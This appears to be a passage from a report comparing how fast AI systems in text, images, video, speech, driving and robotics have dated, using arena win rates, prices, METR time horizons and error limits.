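| Price of matching | lowest current price for the old quality / old system's price at release | Prices for the same finished job |
| Human time of tasks completed | new time horizon / old time horizon | Tasks with measured human times |

A win rate, whether counted directly or calculated from arena ratings, does not reflect important differences that voters cannot see. Voters are more likely to miss factual errors than flaws in a video, so a 70% win rate is a more complete measure of a new video generator than of a new chatbot.

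The number of months until another system matches a given one depends on how many companies are trying. A mediocre driving system might go unmatched for years because hardly anyone else sells one. When no match exists yet, the data give only a minimum. A system that came out 20 months ago and still has no equal has lasted "more than 20 months", which people easily misread as 20.

The OECD records prices for text per million tokens, for transcription per hour of audio and for pictures per hundred. Dividing the old price by the new one removes the unit, but the ratios are comparable across modalities only if both prices buy the same finished job. If a designer needed eight attempts to get a usable picture from the old generator and needs two from the new one, each usable picture costs a quarter as much, even if the list price is unchanged.

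The time a task takes people is a poor measure of its difficulty when length is not what makes it hard. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. By the same reasoning, transcribing a ten-hour recording is many short tasks. Human time therefore suits programming or operating a computer much better than transcription or drawing. Data on human time are also scarce because, as *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out, few benchmarks report how long people take.

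### How the lowest achievable error changes the verdict

The share of error removed depends on the lowest error a system could reach, which people often have to guess, even though the measure looks like the most neutral of the five. Suppose a speech recogniser's word error rate falls from 8% to 6%, and a problem-solving model's error rate falls from 90% to 10%. If both could in principle reach zero, the recogniser has removed 25% of its error and the problem solver 89%, so speech recognition seems to have made little progress.

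If the recordings contain mumbled words on which careful transcribers disagree, and no recogniser could get below a 5% error rate, then only 3 of the original 8 percentage points could ever be removed. The new recogniser has removed 2 of those 3. This limit doesn't change how accurate the recogniser is, but it removes most of the case for calling speech recognition a slow field.

The estimate of the lowest achievable error matters most for systems already close to that limit. The recogniser's share would be 50% with a limit of 4% and 100% with a limit of 6%. Raising the problem solver's limit from zero to 5% only increases its share from 89% to 94%. If nobody has measured the limit, for instance by having two people transcribe the same recordings independently, a range is better than a single figure. For this recogniser, the range would be 25% to 67% if the highest plausible limit is 5%.

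Human performance is a poor substitute for the limit because AI systems can exceed it. OSWorld tests ordinary desktop jobs, such as changing a setting or editing a document. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), people completed 72.36% of its tasks and the best model in the original evaluation completed 12.24%, while leading agents exceeded 85% on the Verified version by July 2026. If the human error rate of 27.64% were the lowest achievable, these agents would have removed over 120% of the removable error. With a limit of zero, the share is at least 83%. The two versions of the test may differ somewhat in difficulty, but that would not make a share above 100% possible.

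### When people can no longer tell

Votes on realism stop measuring progress once people cannot distinguish a generated picture or recording from a real one. Testers can check whether a system has reached this point by mixing real clips into the test. If a generated clip contains no visible sign of its origin, viewers will call it fake as often as they call real clips fake. That rate is usually not 50%, which makes some published results easy to misread. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips of people speaking to volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers called 52.6% of the generated clips fake, which *DF26* describes as near chance. But they called only 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they could still spot many of the generated ones.

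Viewers apparently could not tell videos made by the generator LTX 2.3 from real ones. When it animated the opening frame of a real video, viewers called the result fake 25.2% of the time, almost the same rate as for the real clips. This figure comes from 107 judgements, so the true rate could be about 8 points higher or lower. Software detectors did better than people on the same clips, so researchers could use them to keep measuring progress that viewers no longer notice.

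*DF26* tested a narrow kind of footage, and other footage gives different results. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged clips of historical scenes, film material and nature. They called 43% of the clips generated from text fake, but also 36% of the real ones. They caught 79% of the clips made by animating a still image, the method that fooled people most in *DF26*. The two studies used different generators and scenes. It seems that some generators have reached the limit for some scenes, but that video as a whole has not. The broad trend is less doubtful, since *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) finds that in earlier experiments people's accuracy often approached chance as quality improved.

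Votes on which clip people *prefer* can keep changing after this, because viewers also care about composition, motion and whether the clip shows what they asked for. Among the seven generators whose arena ratings Shykula and colleagues list, Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest, 1,221, and viewers identified 76.5% of its clips as generated. HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest, 1,016, and viewers identified 42.7% of the clips it made from text. Some mismatch is expected, because the ratings cover many kinds of scenes and the experiment covered only people talking. Still, a newer generator's higher rating is weak evidence that the older one's output looks less real.

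Speech has a similar limit, and developers have sometimes claimed too early to have reached it. *TTSDS2* (Minixhofer, Klejch and Bell, 2025) compared 20 systems from 2022 to 2024 that read text aloud in a copied voice. Developers had reported scores equal to those of real recordings for three of the systems and higher scores for four. When 200 new listeners rated all 20 together on a five-point scale, real speech scored highest at 3.70, and the best system scored 3.41. In direct comparisons, however, listeners rated one system about equal to real speech, so the early claims were not all wrong.

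The 3.70 for a real human voice is also the practical top of the scale. The best system (3.41) closed 47% of the gap between the weakest (1.98) and a perfect 5, but 83% of the gap between the weakest and a real human voice. The second figure is better for judging an old voice, since nobody expects synthetic speech to sound more human than real speech. *Iterate to Differentiate* (2026) reports that automatic measures also give the strongest systems nearly identical scores, so they don't easily solve the problem.

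Tests of text and code can be made harder more easily than tests of generated media. When agents had nearly mastered OSWorld, its designers could write longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, but *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that it finished only 20.6% of the new ones. A typical task takes a person about two minutes in the original test and about 1.6 hours in the new one. Testers can also make media tasks harder by asking for longer clips, sound or very exact instructions, but they cannot ask for an image that looks more real than a photograph. A small recent gap in votes on images, next to a large one in mathematics, may therefore mean only that the votes can no longer measure much improvement.

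### METR's time horizons outside software

In a July 2025 METR study, Kwa and Cheng tried to put different modalities on one scale. They extended the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, from software to nine domains, including mathematics contests, science questions, video understanding, computer use and driving.

Outside software, METR used established tests that came with some human data, instead of paying professionals to do timed tasks. How it converted these data to human time could affect its preliminary results. For mathematics, METR divided the average time people spent on a problem by the share who solved it, so a problem that takes ten minutes and that one person in five solves counts as 50 minutes long. For driving, it used data on Tesla's system, where the natural measure is how long the car drives before a person has to take over.

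Video was the hardest modality to compare. The first calculation counted a question about an hour-long video as an hour of work. Readers objected that a person could skip to the relevant part, and one of the researchers found a question of this kind that looked answerable in about three minutes with a searchable transcript. The models also did about equally well on short and long videos. If length hardly affects success, a time horizon for video is close to meaningless.

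The level of the horizon varied widely between domains. The best systems of mid-2025 had a horizon of about an hour and a half in software and a fairly similar one in mathematics. Preliminary results for science questions and driving were also similar. For computer use, where the system views a screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, METR gives a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter, or roughly one to two minutes. It also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

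The domains rank differently by growth rate than by level. The table shows both measures, and the growth rates for mathematics and driving come from the preliminary results. The last column assumes that each rate holds for two years.

| Domain | Level in mid-2025 | Growth | Two-year factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1½ hours | doubling every 4 to 7 months | 11 to 64 |
| Mathematics contests | similar to software | about 50-fold in a year | 2,500 |
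| Tesla's driving | similar to software | about 6-fold in three years | 3 |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar to software | 11 to 64 |

Mathematics is unlikely to sustain a 50-fold yearly rise for long. Measured in minutes, Tesla's driving system was far ahead of computer-use agents, yet a two-year-old version of it would have fallen much less far behind its successor. The level of capability matters when deciding what to entrust to a system, but judging how outdated a two-year-old system is requires the rate of improvement. Computer use was the weakest of the four domains, yet its systems were ageing about as fast as those for software.

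METR summarises the study as finding similar exponential trends in other domains, at different levels. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites it in the same way for computer use. The preliminary results for driving fit that summary badly, but they come from Tesla, which was not necessarily the leader. Its rival Waymo had published figures only since September 2024, and they covered crashes and injuries, not how often a person had to step in. Tesla's sixfold rise is therefore weak evidence about the frontier in driving.

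A capability that starts at a low level can also lag for a long time despite fast growth. If computer use doubled every four months, it would take 21 to 27 months to reach software's mid-2025 level, and software would have improved further by then.

Newer results suggest that the gap was still large in 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only 20% to 24% of the time on tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* that take people less than 45 minutes, so their 50% horizon on this kind of work must be shorter than 45 minutes. METR's estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours on software tasks, at least 16 times as long. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so this ratio is only a rough indication.

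*OSWorld 2.0* also gives a reason to distrust any single time horizon for computer use. Of the tasks that a skilled person could finish within half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. In one task, an advertisement drifts across the screen. A person can easily close it, but an agent working from still screenshots clicks where the close button used to be. Tasks that took people longer tended to be harder for agents, but human completion time predicted agents' success less well than METR had found for software tasks.

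The reason for the low level may have changed as well. METR attributed the 2025 level mainly to poor perception. A year later, the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* could mostly handle the clicking and coding, but they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived while they were working and did not check the result. If the reason has changed, better perception produced much of the past growth and cannot produce much more, which is a reason to be cautious about extending the trend.

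### Minimum rules for a comparison

A claim that one modality has aged faster than another should compare systems of the same type, released the same number of months apart. It should use at least two of the five translations and state the weights used in any average over modalities.

Unequal release gaps can make one field seem to have progressed faster than another when both progressed at the same rate. If capability doubles every six months in two fields, a pair of systems released 18 months apart shows an 8-fold gain, and a pair released 24 months apart shows a 16-fold gain. Comparing different types of product can also distort the result. Comparing a paid image generator from 2024 with a free one from 2026, but a paid chatbot with another paid chatbot, would make image generation seem to progress more slowly, partly because the new generator is a cheaper kind of product.

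A single translation can be badly misleading, as two video generators in *DF26* show. Tencent released HunyuanVideo 1.5, an open system, in November 2025, and Google's commercial Veo 3.1 is dated January 2026. Viewers recognised 42.7% of HunyuanVideo's clips made from text prompts as generated, and 47.5% of Veo's, a difference well within the margin of error. By this measure, the open system had matched Veo two months before Veo came out. But Veo's arena rating was 197 points higher, which means it would win about 76% of votes between the two if the ratings follow the usual formula. Reporting only one of these results would be accurate but would mislead a film-maker choosing between the two generators.

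Averages need weights because different people use AI for different things. In the invented pair above, with both limits at zero, the recogniser's error fell by 25% and the problem solver's by 89%. Equal weights give an average of 57%. A firm that types up doctors' dictation might reasonably give speech a weight of 90%, which would make its average 31%.

The same thing happens within a single modality. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents on six platforms, with 48 tasks for each and a few that combine two devices. The tasks took people about three and a half minutes on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring 68.5% against 77.3% for people, but the gap varied by platform. It beat people on Linux, while no agent completed more than 41.7% of the iPhone tasks, over 33 points below the human rate. On a test made up mostly of Linux tasks, the same agent would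 have outscored people overall.

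## The two-year gap in images, video, speech and physical systems

In blind votes, image and video generators from late 2024 have fallen further behind the current leaders than o1 has in everyday chat. The current leaders would win about 85% of votes against one of the best image generators of October 2024 and about 84% against the best video generator of December 2024. But open and cheaper systems seem to have caught up with the text models of 2024 sooner than with the image generators, so which field has progressed most depends on the measure.

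### Images: FLUX 1.1 Pro and GPT Image 2.5

Black Forest Labs released FLUX 1.1 Pro in October 2024. A sales page, Microsoft's *FLUX1.1 [pro]*, claims the model had the highest rating in Artificial Analysis' image arena at launch. This is plausible, because nothing released by October 2024 scores higher in that arena's current table. The same page gives a release date of 30 June 2025, presumably when Microsoft began to offer the model. Using that date would understate the model's age by about nine months.

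*Image Generators in the Arena* explains that the arena gives two randomly chosen generators the same prompt, and visitors pick the picture that reflects it better. In the September 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, FLUX 1.1 Pro has 890 points, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst leads with 1,195 at its highest setting. The 305-point difference implies that Sunburst would win 85% of votes between them, or 84% to 86% allowing for both margins of error.

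According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, Sunburst is slower than its companion model, Flare, but more precise in detailed creative work. That precision explains almost none of the gap, because Flare scores 1,189 and would also win 85% of votes against FLUX 1.1 Pro.

The choice of the old system matters more. Google's December 2024 version of Imagen 3 now has 915 points, and Sunburst would win 83% of votes against it. But many people made their pictures in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's newest image model at the end of 2024 was still DALL·E 3, from September 2023. DALL·E 3 has 776 points, and Sunburst would win 92% of votes against it. A ChatGPT user who remembers the pictures of late 2024 will therefore see a bigger change than someone who used the best generator available then.

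A second arena shows a larger gap. On 21 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Sunburst first with 1,420 points and FLUX 1.1 Pro 82nd out of 87. It gives no score for FLUX 1.1 Pro, but P-Image, which ranks higher, has 1,030. Sunburst therefore leads by at least 390 points, which implies that it would win at least 90% of votes against FLUX 1.1 Pro.

The two sites have different prompts, voters and competing models, and any of these could explain the difference in the lead. A more expensive setting does not seem to be the reason, because Artificial Analysis found the smaller lead using a setting that costs about 21 cents a picture, while the median cost on Arena was 4 cents. On both sites, most voters would choose the new model's picture, so FLUX 1.1 Pro looks dated.

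FLUX 1.1 Pro seems to have dated slightly less in some kinds of picture than in others. It ranked 74th out of 88 in the art category in the 29 November table from Arena (2026), eight places higher than in the general table a week earlier. Because so many models have similar scores, those eight places could be a difference of only a few points.

### The second year added more than the first

Older copies of the Arena table show the gap growing. In LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), dated 12 October 2025, FLUX 1.1 Pro was 148 points behind the leader, Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0. It was 231 points behind the leader in the February 2026 tables, which OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) reproduces.

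| Date of the table | Months after FLUX 1.1 Pro's release | Leader's advantage | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 12 | 148 points | 70% |
| February 2026 | 16 | 231 points | 79% |
| November 2026 | 25 | at least 390 points | at least 90% |

Each difference is between scores in the same copy of the table. The gain was 148 points in the first twelve months and at least 242 in the next thirteen. Artificial Analysis' table also shows a larger gain in the second year, but the two years are much closer. Seedream 4.0, the best system in that table released by October 2025, is 138 points above FLUX 1.1 Pro, and Sunburst is another 167 points above Seedream.

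The same table also covers the previous two years. DALL·E 2, the best listed system from before October 2022, has 542 points, 348 fewer than FLUX 1.1 Pro. That implies a win rate of 88% for the later model, close to the 85% for the most recent two years. The earlier gap may be overstated, because the table has no version of Midjourney, a popular image generator, from before December 2023. Still, these votes don't support the common impression that pictures improved enormously up to 2024 and only a little afterwards.

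Age alone is a poor guide to how well a generator ranks. Midjourney v6, which led the Artificial Analysis arena early on, is now 115th of 165, but it is only 16 points behind FLUX 1.1 Pro, which came out ten months later. Six systems released in 2026 score lower than FLUX 1.1 Pro. Five of them cost $14 or less per 1,000 images, so their developers were probably aiming for a low price or a small model.

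### The price of a 2024 picture

Sunburst at its highest setting costs more than five times as much as FLUX 1.1 Pro, so it doesn't dominate the older system. Meta's Muse Image does, at least on votes and price. It costs a quarter as much as FLUX 1.1 Pro, and with 1,112 points in Artificial Analysis' table, it would win 78% of votes against the older system. Arena's figures imply at least 79%.

The systems in the next table matched or nearly matched FLUX 1.1 Pro. All prices come from the September 2026 copy, so prices at release may have been different.

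| Released | System | Rating | Price per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | FLUX 1.1 Pro | 890 | $40 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 (second version) | 915 | $40 |
| December 2024 | Luma Photon | 884 | $19 |
| February 2025 | Infinity 8B | 874 | $1.70 |
| April 2025 | Seedream 3.0 | 959 | $30 |
| July 2025 | Kolors 2.1 | 943 | $14 |
| December 2025 | FLUX.2 Dev Flash | 984 | $5 |
| July 2026 | P-Image-Ideogram (lowest setting) | 916 | $3 |

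If these prices already applied in 2024, Imagen 3 scored higher than FLUX 1.1 Pro for the same price within about two months. How far the price fell depends on how close a match the buyer needs. A buyer who needed at least 890 points could have paid $14, about a third of FLUX 1.1 Pro's price, nine months after it came out, while one who would accept 874 points could have paid $1.70, about a twenty-fourth, after only four months. Voters would prefer FLUX 1.1 Pro to Infinity 8B only 52% of the time, so an estate agent who needs hundreds of simple illustrations would hardly notice the difference.

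Image generators that people can run on their own computers have improved less than the best generators overall. FLUX.1 Dev, from August 2024, was the best downloadable generator of late 2024 in Artificial Analysis' table, with 841 points. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 now leads the downloadable generators with 1,035. That 194-point gain implies that Qwen-Image-2.1 would win 75% of comparisons with FLUX.1 Dev. The best generators overall gained 305 points over the same period, from FLUX 1.1 Pro to Sunburst.

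Arena describes Qwen-Image-2.1 as having 87% of the frontier score, which understates the gap. The frontier score is 1,420, so 87% is about 1,235 points, and a model that far behind would lose about 74% of votes to the leader.

### Video: Veo 2, Sora and Seedance 2.0

In December 2024, OpenAI opened its video generator Sora to paying subscribers, and Google DeepMind announced its own, Veo 2, within about a week. Meyer (2024), in *Google DeepMind’s new Veo 2 AI video generator trounces OpenAI’s Sora*, reported that Veo 2 could produce 4K video and that Google claimed better physics. By late February 2025, Veo 2 led Artificial Analysis' video arena, ahead of Sora and Kling 1.5 Pro, according to the Japanese trade magazine CGWORLD (2025).

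Veo 2 is therefore the better choice for measuring how far the frontier moved. But it had a waiting list in January 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Google and Runway race to generate AI video* (2025), while any ChatGPT subscriber could use Sora, so Sora better reflects what changed for most customers.

Arena (2026) listed both systems in its text-to-video table of 12 May 2026. The table names only developers, but OpenEnvision Lab's copy from February includes model names. Based on that copy, Google's entry at 1,164 points is almost certainly Veo 2, and OpenAI's at 1,070 is almost certainly Sora. A ByteDance model led with 1,457. This must be Seedance 2.0, for which *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports a nearly identical score of 1,460.

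Seedance 2.0 would win 84% of votes against Veo 2 and 90% against Sora. Both older systems look dated, though they came out only about fifteen months earlier. The 94-point gap between Veo 2 and Sora is also large. Veo 2 would win 63% of votes against Sora, so the result depends considerably on which of them is chosen to represent December 2024.

A full two-year gap is probably even larger. Arena added Seedance 2.5, Alibaba's Wan 3.0 and Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash to its video tables in August and September 2026. Extending a trend line would be the wrong way to estimate their effect, because the lead grows in steps. On 6 March 2026, a Google model led the table from Arena (2026) with 1,381 points, 215 more than Veo 2, which implies a win rate of 78% over Veo 2. Two months later, Seedance 2.0 had increased the gap to 293 points, which implies a win rate of 84%.

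These win rates also depend on indirect comparisons. Between March and May, the total number of votes rose from about 247,000 to 421,000, but Veo 2's count fell from 7,098 to 6,509 and Sora's from 4,516 to 4,080. Arena had apparently stopped showing the two old systems to voters, so probably few people, if any, have compared them directly with Seedance 2.0. FLUX 1.1 Pro's count on the image table also fell slightly between October 2025 and February 2026. A few hundred new votes comparing each old system directly with its successor would make these estimates more reliable.

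### Sound accounts for part of the gap

Veo 2 and the original Sora produced silent clips. Seedance 2.0 generates speech, sound effects and background audio along with the picture, so voters may prefer it partly for its sound.

OpenEnvision Lab's copy has separate entries for the same Google models with and without sound, which allows a rough estimate of how much sound raises a score. Veo 3 scored 1,340 with sound and 1,256 without, and the faster version scored 1,350 and 1,251, so sound added 84 to 99 points. If it adds the same amount to Seedance 2.0's score, the picture alone accounts for roughly 200 points of Seedance 2.0's 293-point lead over Veo 2, which implies a win rate of about 76% for Seedance 2.0.

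Resolution seems to matter much less. Veo 3.1 with sound scored 1,392 in the higher-resolution version (1080p) and 1,370 in the standard one, a difference within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis lists Seedance 2.0 at 720p, far below the 4K that Google advertised for Veo 2. A cinema that needs very sharp footage for a large screen might therefore have reason to keep an older system that most voters reject.

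Sound can change which current model leads. In June 2026, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 were tied at 1,211 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, but HappyHorse led by 84 points in the silent comparison. None of the systems in the table with sound dates from before September 2025. The old systems could not produce a talking character in a single step, so for a customer who needs one, there is no rating gap to convert into a win rate.

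It is harder to establish whether anything dominates the old video systems. A Sora subscriber paid $20 a month for up to 50 clips at 480p, or 40 cents a clip if they used the whole allowance and nothing else in the subscription. Artificial Analysis lists prices of $0.30 to $30 per minute of 1080p video for current systems. These prices are for different products, so their ratio would not be meaningful.

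Downloadable systems provide better evidence. Tencent released one, HunyuanVideo 1.5, in November 2025, eleven months after Google announced Veo 2. The two tied in the May table, with HunyuanVideo 1.5 scoring 1,170 and Veo 2 scoring 1,164. Anyone with a suitable computer could therefore make videos that voters rated as highly as Veo 2's, paying only for hardware and electricity.

Votes are also weak evidence of whether a video generator is *outperformed* on tasks with a right answer. Stanford HAI describes tests with more than 18,000 clips in which Google's Veo 3 simulated buoyancy and solved mazes without training on those tasks. Comparing the share of mazes that Veo 2 and a current system each solve would usefully complement the votes, since a viewer can enjoy a clip in which the ball passes through a maze wall.

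People can prefer one of two clips even when both are obviously artificial, so a win rate of 84% does not show that current clips look real either. Testing realism would mean showing viewers a mix of unlabelled clips of the same scenes from Veo 2, a current generator and a real camera.

### Speech

The best synthetic voices of 2024 had little room left to sound more natural. In the listening test by Minixhofer and colleagues, the best system scored 0.29 points below real speech, about a fifth of the gap between the weakest and best systems.

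An audiobook made with the best AI voice of 2024 may not sound very dated beside a new one, at least when compared one sentence at a time. Newer voices could still be much better at acting out dialogue or keeping a character consistent through a whole chapter. Settling the question would take a blind test in which a late-2024 voice and a late-2026 voice read the same chapter.

For speech recognition, both systems should transcribe the same recordings, and their transcripts should follow the same rules for numbers and spelling. Otherwise a system that writes "20" where the answer key has "twenty" would appear to make errors. Clean and noisy recordings need separate results, because averaging them can hide where the improvement is.

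Suppose a newer speech recogniser lowers the word error rate from 2.0% to 1.6% on clean speech and from 15% to 10% on speech recorded in a busy restaurant. Per 1,000 words, it makes 4 fewer mistakes on the clean speech and 50 fewer on the restaurant speech. A podcaster with a good microphone could keep the old system, while a journalist who interviews people in cafés should replace it.

### Driving and robots

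A driving service can improve its software and still have more crashes per mile if it starts driving in more difficult places. Suppose the old software has 2 crashes per million miles in quiet suburbs and 6 in city centres. It drives 90% of its miles in the suburbs, so its overall rate is 2.4. The new software has 1.5 in the suburbs and 4.5 in city centres, a quarter fewer in each, but it drives half its miles in city centres, so its overall rate is 3.0, a quarter higher.

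Applying the old mix of roads to the new software's rates removes the effect of the larger service area and gives 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 1.8 crashes per million miles, a quarter below the old 2.4. The same correction works for weather or time of day if the company publishes its miles in enough detail. The definition of a crash must also stay the same, because a count of every scraped bumper in one year can't be compared with a count of only injuries in the next.

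METR's preliminary figure of a sixfold rise for Tesla's system over three years can't substitute for a measure of the two years after late 2024, because it ends in mid-2025 and misses most of that period. Waymo's crash and injury figures would be a better starting point because they begin at about the right time, in September 2024.

Comparisons of old and new robot software should use the same arm and the same objects, because otherwise a better gripper could account for the improvement. They also need enough trials. If the old program folds a towel in 12 of 20 attempts and the new one in 16 of 20, the success rate rises from 60% to 80%, but the standard error of that difference is 14 percentage points, so the result could easily be luck. With 100 attempts each, the same two rates would differ by more than three standard errors.

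### The fields side by side

The next table repeats the text and code values from the earlier comparisons. A dash means the pair has not been assessed, though suitable tests may well exist.

| Field | Old and new system | Months apart | Measure | Old value | New value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | o1, Gemini 4 Carbon | 23 | Arena rating | 1,305–1,436 | 1,527 | Looks dated (63–78% win rate) |
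| General capability | o1, GPT-6 Astra | 20½ | Epoch Capabilities Index | 142.7 | 166 | Outperformed |
| Software tasks | o1, Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 | 50% time horizon | about 35 min (estimated) | about 12 h | Outperformed |
| Images | FLUX 1.1 Pro, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 23 | Artificial Analysis rating | 890 | 1,195 | Looks dated (85%) |
| Images, with price | FLUX 1.1 Pro, Muse Image | 21 | Rating; price per 1,000 | 890; $40 | 1,112; $10 | Dominated |
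| Video | Veo 2, Seedance 2.0 | 15 | Arena rating | 1,164 | 1,457 | Looks dated (84%) |
| Video | Sora, Seedance 2.0 | 15 | Arena rating | 1,070 | 1,457 | Looks dated (90%) |
| Speech recognition | – | – | Word error rate | – | – | – |
| Speech synthesis | – | – | Blind preference | – | – | – |
| Driving | – | – | Crashes per mile | – | – | – |
| Robot manipulation | – | – | Success rate | – | – | – |

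Each row uses a separate rating scale, so only the win rates can be compared across rows. Video reached about the same win rate as images in eight fewer months, so its gap is more impressive than it looks in the table.

OpenEnvision Lab's copy allows a fairer comparison of three fields, because all the ratings come from one site's tables for the same month and the three older systems were released within three months of one another. In February 2026, the leading image generator would have won 79% of votes against FLUX 1.1 Pro, and the leading video generator would have won 79% against Veo 2. The leading model for answering questions in text about uploaded pictures would have won only 64% against o1. Judged by these votes, image and video generators had dated considerably faster than models that answer questions about pictures.

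Other measures change the order:

| Measure | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the newer leader | 63–78% | 85% to over 90% | 84% |
| Months until an open system matched the old one | 7 at most | 10 or 11 | 11 at most |
| Price of matching after about nine months | 1/42 | about 1/3 | – |

Text ranks last by win rate but first on the other two measures. An open model had passed o1 on Epoch AI's index by July 2025. Among image generators, the downloadable Qwen Image tied with FLUX 1.1 Pro in August 2025, ten months after FLUX 1.1 Pro's release, and HunyuanImage 3.0 was clearly ahead of it a month later.

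The two results are compatible because many chat requests are too easy to show the difference between o1 and its successors. Others probably caught up so quickly partly because many companies compete to sell text models.

The ranking by win rate is much more reliable than the ranking by price, at least for images against text. Even the lowest win rate estimated for images, 84%, is above the highest for everyday chat, 78%. The ranking by price depends on which models are compared. The figure for text uses GPT-4o, which was not the best text model of late 2024. If Infinity 8B is accepted as a match for FLUX 1.1 Pro, the price of images fell to a twenty-fourth within four months, which is about as fast as the price of text fell.
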